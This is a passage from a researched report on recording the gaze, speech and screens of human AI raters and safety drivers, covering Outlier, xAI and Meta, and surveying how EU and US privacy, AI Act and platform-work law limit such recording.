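The evidence is weaker for IrpiMedia's report that the tracking software passed data to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Hetzscholdt's summary notes that Persona lists these companies as suppliers it uses only for some of its services. The list gives regulators a reason to ask whether the companies received Outlier workers' passports or face data, but it doesn't show that they did.

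### Scale AI's reply

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on October 28. It said it discloses its data practices, requires contributors' consent, and collects data to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' AI models. By this account, the company monitors raters to manage them and uses only their finished work for training.

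The argument that Outlier disclosed its practices has some support. Outlier tells contributors in its *Privacy Policy* that it may ask for a driver's license or other identification and that it collects data about their activity on the platform. Popular AI found that the March 2026 version also covered selfies, facial measurements and sharing personal information with advertising networks, and allowed the company to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction. Someone who read the policy closely would have known about much of what noyb objects to, though disclosure alone may not make those practices lawful.

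The company also has a fraud problem. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, from AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement that shows an Outlier dashboard. A customer who pays for a physicist's judgment has good reason to want a physicist doing the work. Someone can sell an account after passing the first identity check, so there is even a case for repeating the check.

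That argument doesn't apply to advertising trackers. A TikTok tracker seems unlikely to help Scale AI verify a physicist or calculate their pay, and sending page details to outside companies could make it harder to keep projects confidential.

Consent is a more difficult part of the defense. On some projects, Scale AI uses a separate tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Popular AI examined the company's notice about this tool, dated August 19, 2026. The screenshots can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale AI deletes them after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. It can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, in severe cases based on a single screenshot.

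Contributors start this tool themselves, but Scale AI says in the notice that it does not rely on their consent as its legal basis. A worker who refuses can stay on Outlier and take unmonitored projects, but can't do paid sessions on the monitored ones. They may lose very little income if there is plenty of other work, but can lose a week's income if there isn't.

People whose information appears on a worker's screen have even less say over being recorded than the worker does. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that Scale AI paid people to comb through Instagram accounts to train AI. A screenshot taken during this work could include the profile of someone who has never heard of Outlier.

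noyb asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. By November 3, a week after the filing, they had not established any wrongdoing.

### Why raters find it hard to refuse

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe these 160 people and not the whole industry.

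The median wage was $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. IrpiMedia reports that several workers on Outlier see the same batch of tasks at once and have to click on one before someone else takes it. A former worker whom the outlet calls Clara said she rushed through each task so that others wouldn't take the next one.

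Bonuses add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, told Reuters that Outlier had offered workers $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked the full 24 hours would have 7.2 minutes per task.

In the US survey, 86% of raters said that the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. One worker said of the company's metrics that "no one gave me straight answers on what was being collected and for what". This uncertainty makes monitoring especially threatening, because raters can't tell which pause or mistake might count against them.

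About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, supposedly for breaking community guidelines, until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no reason, but never received an explanation that could confirm this.

Employment status makes such decisions harder to challenge. About a fifth of the respondents were independent contractors, who in the US generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had misclassified workers as contractors and underpaid them. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor had dropped its own investigation of Scale AI. The company says it works to ensure that contributors "are paid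 fairly".

Working at home is one of the job's main attractions, but it also exposes more of a rater's life to monitoring. One respondent in Pennsylvania rates content while her young daughter plays and naps nearby. Of those surveyed, 34% reported a disability, and some said they took the job because poor health kept them from working elsewhere. Gaze data could therefore reveal signs of illness in an unusually large share of these workers.

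### Similar conditions in other countries

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers on four continents. One worker, a British student called John, earned $15 an hour on Outlier, but 12 of his first 48 hours were unpaid training, which reduced his average pay to $11.25 an hour, below the UK minimum wage. The reporters also cite a 2022 study which found that platform workers in the Global South were unpaid for an average of 7.8 of their 22.7 weekly hours.

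Several Outlier workers described an on-screen timer from Hubstaff, a company that makes software for monitoring remote workers. Workers could pause it to use the toilet, but the break didn't count as working time. If they ran past a task's time limit, they could give up the task or continue at a lower rate, which on some projects eventually fell to nothing. A timer can have a large effect on pay even though it records much less than a camera.

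Other research covers poorer countries. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) draws on work with a content moderators' union, a survey of 81 workers and nine months of observations. It found content moderation in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, with 17 major firms serving mostly North American and European clients. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, links the outsourcing of data work to high youth unemployment and weak regulation in parts of Asia and Africa. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that data labelers often don't know whom they are working for. They may also not know who will see a recording of them.

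These studies use different methods and often recruit through unions or personal contacts, so they can't show how common close monitoring is. Their findings are much more consistent on why it is hard for workers to resist monitoring. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told AlgorithmWatch that delivery workers can meet on the street, but data workers usually know each other only through Facebook groups, if at all. This isolation makes it hard to bargain for the kind of limit that UPS drivers won.

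### Companies that recorded their own staff

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, went further than screens and keyboards. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the company had asked some of its raters, whom it calls tutors, to record videos of themselves talking with a colleague for 15 to 30 minutes. The purpose was to teach Grok about facial expressions. A consent form gave xAI permanent rights to their likeness, and some staff refused because they worried about how the company might use their faces. The Wall Street Journal later reported that xAI had told staff that providing the data was a job requirement, which casts doubt on how freely others had agreed.

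Meta promised not to use its 2026 recordings of employees' mouse movements and keystrokes in performance reviews, but that promise did not by itself give employees a right to refuse to be recorded.

Both companies wanted to record people so that a system could learn from their behavior. As reported, neither program was designed to find out what an overseer noticed before correcting an AI system.

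| Case | Screen, mouse or keys | Face | Speech | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier: outside trackers, as alleged | Mouse, keys and page details | No | No | No |
| Outlier: screen-monitoring tool | Screen pictures, sometimes video | No | No | No |
| Outlier: identity checks | No | Selfies and face video | Policy allows audio recordings | Not reported |
| Hubstaff timer, as workers described it | Working time | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
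| xAI's recordings of raters | Not reported | Video of expressions | Conversations | Not reported |
| Meta's recordings of staff | Mouse and keys | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these cases involved tracking where raters looked as they graded. Someone could in principle estimate gaze from the face videos recorded in the identity checks or at xAI, but those videos were not made while a rater was grading an answer, and they couldn't explain the rater's verdict.

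### What gaze or speech would add

The rater in the earlier example looks up a drug dose in another tab and then rejects the answer that got it wrong. A session-replay script runs only inside the page that contains it, so it would record a pause on Outlier but not the lookup. If the lookup takes 15 seconds, a tool that captures the screen once a minute has a one in four chance of catching it. Continuous screen video would catch it every time, without gaze data.

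Gaze data would be more useful when the rater finds the mistake without leaving the page. The data could show that the rater went back to one of the two answers several times before rejecting it. But a webcam's estimate of where the rater is looking can be off by several lines of text, so engineers would still have to guess which sentence mattered. If the rater checked a book on the desk, the engineers would see only that the rater had looked away from the screen.

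A short spoken reason, such as "The dose is ten times too high," could settle the matter. But explaining takes time, which is a problem for people paid by the task. Suppose a rater earning $15 an hour does 12 tasks an hour for 29 hours a week and spends 20 seconds explaining each verdict. The explanations would take almost two hours a week and cost about $29, or eight cents per task. The rater would lose that money if the platform didn't pay for the time. Typing a reason might take longer, but it would avoid recording the rater's voice or any child in the room.

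Time pressure would also make gaze data harder to interpret. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A rater in a hurry may skip a paragraph that contains a serious mistake, and a system trained on that gaze data could wrongly learn that the paragraph didn't matter.

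If a platform added gaze data to its existing automated checks, it could also suspend careful raters because a webcam made them appear to skip words they had read. Those raters would need to see the recording to defend themselves, but the four workers who asked Outlier for their data say they never received a reply.

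## What does the law let an employer record?

In most of the European Union and the United States, a company could legally store at least some eye video, gaze data and speech from its safety drivers and raters to train a system, but the conditions are very different. EU law requires the company to justify each kind of recording and bans some inferences from them. US law varies by state. Illinois requires a signed release before a company scans a worker's face or makes a voiceprint, and in September 2026 California passed a law against using AI to infer employees' emotions. A company that records lawfully can still break the law later by running certain software on the recording.

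### When gaze counts as biometric data

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Gaze data labeled with a driver's name qualify, and so do data labeled with a code if the company can look up whose code it is. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone, which may include a contractor who can't look up the code. The argument that coded data aren't personal is weaker for voices and long gaze recordings, because software can recognize people from either.

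The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9's ban on processing biometric data applies only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and it has a list of exceptions. Under the regulation's preamble, for example, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them with technical means that allow identification.

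Whether the biometric rule in Article 9 covers a gaze recording depends on how the recording is used. If a company trains a driving network on gaze data, the rule probably doesn't apply, because the company isn't trying to identify anyone, even if the data would let it recognize every driver in the fleet. The rule does apply if the company turns the same data into signatures to check that a rater hasn't sold their account. The same distinction holds for eye video and speech.

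### Health data and overheard conversations

The GDPR protects personal data that reveal something about a person's health, whatever the purpose of the processing, and the Court of Justice has read this protection broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that online orders for nonprescription medicines count as health data even though customers may be buying them for someone else. A company that searched gaze data for signs of Parkinson's disease would therefore probably be processing health data, even if most of the drivers it flagged were healthy.

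It is less clear whether gaze data are health data before anyone analyzes them. Guidelines on video from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, say that footage falls under Article 9 when the operator processes it to deduce sensitive information. A broader rule that covered unanalyzed gaze data would also cover nearly all workplace video, because video can show that someone limps.

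Recording speech is riskier, because it may capture a driver phoning a clinic during a break. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The case concerned visits to websites and apps. If a court applied the same reasoning to a shift-long audio file, one call to a clinic could make the whole file unlawful unless an exception applied.

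The exceptions don't fit the plan well. One lets doctors and others bound by professional secrecy assess whether an employee is fit for work, which is unrelated to training a car. Another is explicit consent, which is hard for an employer to obtain.

### Why a signed form is rarely enough

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the EDPB considers this unlikely when an employer asks for it, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Its 2020 guidelines on consent describe an exception close to the present case. A film crew will be filming in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there to consent to being filmed. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during the filming and is not penalized.

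An employer could try to copy that arrangement by offering drivers who decline the same pay and comparable routes in cars without recorders. This would be harder on a rating platform if only the recorded projects had enough work. Workers can also withdraw their consent at any time, so the company would need a way to find and remove their data.

Most employers would instead rely on "legitimate interests". The company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for it, and show that the workers' interests and rights do not outweigh its own. Building a car that notices cyclists is a good reason to collect data, so the hardest part will often be showing that the company needs all the data it collects. In the fleet described earlier, recording everything produces 200,000 hours a year, while clips around interventions plus a random sample of ordinary driving come to about 4,200.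 A company that keeps every hour would have to explain why the smaller collection is inadequate. It would also have to justify each type of data separately, because it might need the driver's spoken reason but not pupil size.

The company would almost certainly have to write a data protection impact assessment before it started. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the regulators' guidance lists systematic monitoring, new technology and employees' weak position as signs of high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures that would reduce them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the company has to consult the regulator before recording anyone.

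In December 2024 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for a cruder form of such monitoring. The company filmed staff continuously, with sound, and used software that took regular screenshots and logged supposed inactivity. It had also failed to carry out an impact assessment.

These duties also apply when people label the recordings. *Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) points to CNIL guidance that treats data annotation as processing under the GDPR. People whose data a company collected can ask whether annotators worked on that data, so a safety driver could ask whether analysts had labeled the driver's glances.

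An employer would need a separate justification to use the recordings for discipline, because the GDPR lets a company use data only for the purposes for which it collected them and for compatible ones. A driver who was told that the camera would help train the car would have a strong objection if a manager later used it to count looks at a phone. An employer that lets software make the disciplinary decision also risks a fine. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

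National law can add conditions. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, has a say over any technical device that can monitor their behavior or performance. A German employer with a works council could not decide alone to install gaze trackers, no matter how good its impact assessment was.

### Inferring emotions under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the GDPR, the act doesn't require biometric data to allow identification, so measurements of the eyes or voice can count even if nobody could recognize the worker from them.

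Recording gaze does not by itself break the EU's ban on emotion recognition. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a school may use eye-tracking software during online exams to see where students look, because the software infers no emotion, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention. By analogy, a company could log which of two answers a rater was reading, but it would seriously risk breaking the ban if it scored the rater's interest from their face and eyes.

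The law is less clear about pupil size. Engineers might want to find the moments when a driver's pupils suddenly widened, because the driver may have noticed something the car missed. If the software labels those moments "surprise", it is inferring an emotion listed in the act's preamble. A label such as "pupil widened by 20%" would be safer. A network trained on the raw measurements might learn to link widened pupils with surprise even without that label, and no court has decided whether that would count as inferring an emotion.

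Fatigue isn't on the list, because the preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, and gives systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers and pilots as an example. A drowsiness alarm is therefore lawful under this provision even without the safety exception. The Commission reads that exception as covering only the protection of life and health. A company might argue that detecting a driver's surprise makes future cars safer, but that benefit is indirect, and a company training a chatbot could not make the same argument.

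The act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Employers who use one must tell workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. This category would probably cover a system like the one Uber adopted after the Tempe crash, which reported inattentive drivers to a supervisor. It probably wouldn't cover a gaze tracker that only supplies training data for a car, because the tracker's intended purpose isn't to judge the driver.

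These duties, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in employment and biometrics, among other fields. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the agreement to delay them, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. The ban on inferring emotions already applies.

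### Extra limits for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who get paid work through an online platform, whether or not they are employees. Many raters fit this description, while safety drivers usually don't. The directive prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
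- process data about private conversations;
- collect personal data while the person is neither offering nor doing platform work;
- infer health, disability, union membership and several other sensitive traits;
- identify a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database.

A platform may still compare a worker's face with that same worker's stored picture. But it could not search a rater's gaze data for dyslexia, even if the rater agreed. A microphone that picked up a rater talking to a partner would also be a problem, even if the company promised not to listen.

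Directives generally bind private companies only after governments write them into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labor minister had already said the country would be late.

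The raters in the Outlier complaints live in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and of these countries only Italy met the deadline. The GDPR still applies in the other three, but raters there can't yet rely on a simple ban and must argue about purpose and necessity. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act swiftly and fully. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the opportunity to weaken existing labor law.

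### Cameras built into cars

New cars in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers, and many carmakers use a camera aimed at the driver's face. An employer can't simply use this built-in equipment to record gaze, because the EU's General Safety Regulation forbids these systems to record continuously or to keep more data than they need for the warnings. The systems must process the data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterward and never make it available to third parties.

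A company can't build a gaze archive from that data stream, whatever its reasons. It could install a separate camera or give drivers tracking glasses, and the GDPR would then apply as usual. The regulation doesn't make clear whether one camera could feed both the warning system and a separate recorder, so a fleet operator in the EU should budget for separate cameras.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

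In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that delayed the AI Act's duties is now law, but the GDPR amendments are not. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament has its own position.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this and kept the existing definition. Coded gaze data would therefore remain personal data for an employer who holds the key.

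The other proposed changes would help companies more. One would permit biometric checks, but Addleshaw Goddard describes this as limited to authentication under the user's sole control. That would cover unlocking a laptop with a face, but probably not a central store of every rater's gaze signature. Another is an exemption for sensitive data in AI development, which could help a company whose audio archive contains an occasional call to a clinic. Lexgo says the data protection authorities want to improve this exemption.

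A third change would treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that such processing would automatically become lawful. noyb campaigns against the proposal and interprets it as broadly as possible, but acknowledges that people would keep a right to object in specific cases. If the change passes, an employer training a car on gaze data would meet the legitimate-interest test much more easily. The change should make less difference to an employer who wants to discipline drivers, although a company could try to describe automated discipline as a use of AI too.

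Workers could also find it harder to obtain their own recordings. The proposal would let companies resist a request for personal data if the worker wanted it for something other than data protection, such as evidence in a dispute over dismissal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers used their right of access to learn how the company's software affected their work, and an Amsterdam appeal court ordered disclosure in 2023. The researchers think such an order would become harder to win. They work from a union perspective, but their concern also applies to a safety driver, who would need the gaze record most when the employer was using it against them.

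### Illinois and the signed release

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The most important state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers a fixed list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The act expressly allows employers to make the release a condition of the job, which is the kind of pressure that makes consent doubtful under the GDPR.

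Truck drivers have used this law against companies that supply in-cab cameras. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a driver alleged that the camera in his truck scanned his facial geometry without the required notice and release. A federal judge let the case continue, which means that a supplier, and not only the employer, may need the driver's release. The ruling doesn't establish that Samsara's camera made such scans, because at that early stage judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Drivers brought similar claims against Lytx, another camera supplier, which later settled.

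Voice cases depend on the difference between a recording and a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer said that the restaurant's automated drive-through system analyzed the pitch, volume and duration of his speech. The judge found it plausible that the system extracted enough information to identify him, and refused to dismiss the claim. If speaker-recognition software makes a signature from an ordinary recording of a driver saying "cyclist on the right", that signature is very probably a voiceprint, although the recording itself is not.

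A sequence of gaze positions is neither an iris scan nor a measurement of the face, so a company could perhaps identify workers by their eye movements without collecting any of the listed identifiers. But a tracker may scan the iris or the shape of the face to calculate where someone is looking. Perkins Coie's *The Intricacies of Gaze Tracking* (2024) notes that courts have begun to consider gaze in lawsuits over online exam monitoring. It names no ruling that settles whether the law covers gaze data.

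In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the Illinois act covers a scan only if it can identify someone. Under that reading, software that locates a pupil and then discards the image may fall outside the law. But an employer has the worker's name on file, which makes it easier to argue that its scans can identify people.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a court may award a worker $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proof of any other harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that each scan was a separate violation. For a fleet of 100 drivers working a combined 25,000 shifts a year, one negligent scan per shift could have led to $25 million in damages. Illinois changed the law in August 2024 to allow one recovery per person for repeated collection by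 the same method, which reduces that figure to $100,000, still much more than the cost of getting signed consent forms.

### Recording speech in the United States

Federal wiretapping law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. A driver who has agreed to wear a microphone can therefore record their own conversations for the employer under federal law. The driver's consent would not cover two passengers talking to each other in the back seat.

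California is stricter and prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. A driver alone in the car who says why they braked isn't having a conversation, so recording that remark raises little difficulty. If the driver is on the phone, the company needs the other person's consent as well. The employer also needs everyone's consent when a rater's microphone picks up a private conversation at home, where it can't warn people with a notice as it could on a car's dashboard.

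California's vehicle code also restricts what people may mount on a windshield, but it allows event recorders that save no more than 30 seconds before and after a trigger. A clip with 20 seconds before an intervention and 10 seconds after it would fit that limit, but a windshield recording of the whole shift would not. Employers must give drivers free, unedited copies of recordings within five days of a request.

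Workers at larger California companies also have rights under the state's consumer privacy law, including the right to see what data a business has collected about them and to ask the business to delete it. The law doesn't require an employer to get permission before recording gaze.

### California's new surveillance laws

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work. The most relevant, AB 1883, bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). It sets no starting date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

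California's enacted ban on predicting emotions is not limited to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. Software that inferred from a transcript that a driver was angry would break the California rule. The European Commission's guidelines would leave the same software outside the EU AI Act's ban because it used only words.

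AB 1883 covers "employees" and defines employing someone broadly, as engaging them or permitting them to work. An earlier draft expressly included independent contractors, but the final text does not. A freelance rater in California may therefore have to prove that the platform misclassified them before AB 1883 protects them. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleges such misclassification in his lawsuit.

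The safety provision is poorly drafted. It permits an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that any tool used for safety is lawful, even one that infers emotions, or that safety tools are lawful only if they avoid the two banned practices. HR Dive summarizes the law as permitting tools used for safety. The bill's history gives some support to that reading, because legislators removed a condition in the April draft that allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotions or collect neural data.

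Under the broader reading, a camera that warned an enraged driver to pull over would be lawful, but it is much less clear that a company could use the camera's emotion labels to train a car. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The fleet of 100 would face at most $50,000 if each driver counted as one violation, but a year of recording could cost $12.5 million if each shift did.

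AB 1331, signed the same day, protects only workplace bathrooms. Many summaries make it sound far broader. Even the one at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) refers to break rooms, locker rooms and off-duty hours, which the enacted text below it doesn't cover. Employers generally can't monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, and employees can usually leave surveillance devices outside. A driver could therefore take off their tracking glasses before going in. If the glasses have prescription lenses, the company should also supply an ordinary pair.

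Another of the new laws bars employers from relying on AI to decide whether to fire someone. A company in California could not let software fire a driver after it counted too many downward glances.

### Is pupil size neural data?

AB 1883 defines neural data as information that is generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". Someone could argue that this covers pupil size. Peripheral nerves (those outside the brain and spinal cord) control the muscles that widen and narrow the pupil, so its width reflects their activity. By the same argument, the definition would also cover gaze data, because similar nerves move the eyes.

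The stronger argument is that eye-tracking data is not neural data. An eye tracker measures the position and size of a visible part of the body. Nerve activity has to be inferred from those measurements, and the definition of neural data excludes such inferences. If it included them, typing, walking and speaking would all produce neural data, because nerves control every muscle involved.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis of the April draft, also suggests that gaze recordings are not neural data. It gives a headband that records brain waves to detect fatigue as an example of neural monitoring, but calls eye movements biometric data. The draft also separately banned inferences from the way people walk, which would have been largely unnecessary if every sign of nerve activity were neural data. A court would therefore probably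 treat ordinary gaze and pupil recordings as lawful under this part of AB 1883, but no court has ruled on it. This reasoning does not cover sensors that record electrical signals from the brain, and whether employers could use those for safety would depend on the ambiguous safety provision.

### What employers object to

Employers mainly complained that AB 1883 would ban useful tools by accident. The April draft prohibited tools that identified workers taking part in protected activity, and a coalition that included the industry group TechNet and the California Grocers Association pointed out that a security camera can't switch off automatically during a strike. The coalition also asked legislators to allow in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving and software that detects spoken calls for help. Local governments worried that courts might apply the draft to ordinary badges and GPS trackers.

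Legislators accepted much of this. They dropped the provisions on protected activity, facial recognition and gait, and left independent contractors out of the definition. The objection about unsafe driving was strong, but the case for excluding contractors was weaker. The coalition argued that contractors do specific jobs under contracts that set the terms, but a rating platform may monitor its freelancers as closely as any employer monitors its staff.

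In Illinois, companies objected that damages could be far out of proportion to any harm. White Castle estimated that counting every fingerprint scan as a separate violation could cost it more than $17 billion, and the 2024 amendment largely addressed that concern. In the EU, supporters of the Digital Omnibus emphasize the cost of compliance. According to Turki, the Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, although the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. For the fleet in the earlier example, the paperwork would probably cost less than the equipment. The limits on what the company may keep and infer would affect its plan more than the paperwork would.

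### Each stream under each law

"Allowed" in the table means only that the law named at the top of the column doesn't forbid the practice. The Platform Work Directive applies only to platform workers, and most member states haven't yet passed the national legislation to implement it.

| Stream or use | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive | Illinois biometric act | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
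| Eye video | Conditional | Allowed | Conditional | Conditional if software scans the iris or face | Allowed |
| Gaze data | Conditional | Allowed | Conditional | Unsettled | Probably allowed |
| Pupil size | Conditional | Allowed | Conditional | Unsettled | Probably allowed |
| Speech | Conditional | Allowed | Private conversations barred | Recording allowed, voiceprint conditional | Allowed, but other state law may require everyone's consent |
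| Inferring emotions | Conditional | Barred from eyes, face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons | Barred | Allowed | Barred; safety use unsettled |
| Inferring health | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Conditional from December 2027 if used to judge workers | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

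## Does being recorded change how overseers look, speak and intervene?

A lawful recording is useful only if the overseer behaves much as usual while it runs. Suppose a safety driver who knows about the eye tracker starts checking the right-hand mirror before every turn, because good drivers do that. If one of those glances reveals a cyclist, it will look the same in the recording as the routine ones.

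Some changes would be welcome. For example, a driver who puts the phone away because of the camera makes the car safer and produces a better record to learn from. Changes are harmful when what overseers do no longer reflects what they notice. Experiments have tested whether recording has this effect on gaze to a limited extent, but hardly at all for interventions or spoken reasons.

### People who know that a device is tracking their eyes

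The best-known experiment is Risko and Kingstone's *Eyes wide shut* (2010). According to Wong and Stephen's *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (2019), 24 students in that experiment worked alone in a room with a swimsuit calendar on the wall. Half wore an eye tracker, and a hidden camera filmed the other half. Those wearing the tracker were less likely to look at the calendar. In a follow-up, people who wore a tracker but believed it was off behaved like people without one, so the effect depended on believing the tracker was on.

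Nasiopoulos, Risko and colleagues (2014), in *Wearable computing*, tested how long the effect lasts. They divided 82 people into four groups. Everyone spent five minutes walking around a building counting colored squares, then six minutes on a computer task in the room with the calendar, and finally one minute waiting alone. A camera hidden in the calendar recorded whether they looked at it during that last minute.

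| When the person wore the tracker | Looked at the calendar |
|---|---|
| Never | 85% |
| From the computer task onward | 45% |
| From the start | 80% |
| From the start, with a second calibration before the computer task | 45% |

The drop from 85% to 45% comes from groups of only about 20 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 67 percentage points. Still, a few minutes of ordinary activity clearly made people forget the tracker, and recalibrating it reminded them. Nasiopoulos and colleagues conclude that people's attention had moved elsewhere, not that they had stopped caring about the tracker.

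This is a problem for a fleet that calibrates three times per shift, because each calibration could bring the effect back. In the experiment, the effect was still present after the six-minute computer task. Analysts could discard the first 15 minutes after each calibration, which would remove 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 9% of the data. The 15 minutes is a guess, because nobody has measured the effect on a driver.

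Wong and Stephen's own experiment gives less reason to expect the effect to fade. They showed 63 students in Malaysia short videos of objects, faces and people from the waist up. A tracker built into the screen recorded everyone, but the students saw only two dummy cameras on top of the screen. About half saw a light on each camera and believed the cameras were tracking their eyes. The others saw the lights go off and were told they were not being tracked.

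Students who believed their gaze was being tracked spent less time looking at bodies. When they watched women's faces, they looked longer at the mouth and less at the eyes, which fits a local norm against prolonged eye contact. These effects were small, and some barely reached statistical significance in a study that made many comparisons. They did not weaken over a session of about half an hour, perhaps because the lit cameras stayed in view.

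Believing they were being tracked made no measurable difference to how the students looked at objects such as planes and bouncing balls, or to their memory for faces (86% correct in one group and 85% in the other). This is mildly reassuring for traffic, which consists mostly of objects. But a driver can get into trouble for looking at a phone or missing a cyclist, whereas nobody could have blamed the students for looking at a ball or missing one.

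The two experiments leave an employer with a dilemma, because a light that shows when the recorder is running is fairer to the driver but may also keep reminding them to look where they should. Nasiopoulos and colleagues advise researchers who want natural gaze to avoid drawing attention to the tracker, while Wong and Stephen point out that those who want to deter certain looks could add reminders.

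Longer recordings outside the laboratory are rarer. *How we browse* (2021) recorded people's web browsing for two weeks and compared the first week with the second, on the theory that awareness of the recording would fade. Only 2 of 31 people said afterward they had changed their behavior. The comparison could not have detected a change that lasted the whole two weeks, and people may not notice changes in their own habits.

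People may also forget the tracker when their work is demanding. *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* makes this argument about conversations between strangers, based on the researchers' impressions rather than a measurement. If it is right, a driver's gaze should be most natural in the seconds before an emergency. Drivers have far more time to think about the camera during long uneventful stretches, and engineers need natural gaze from those stretches for comparison.

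### What monitoring does to stress and performance

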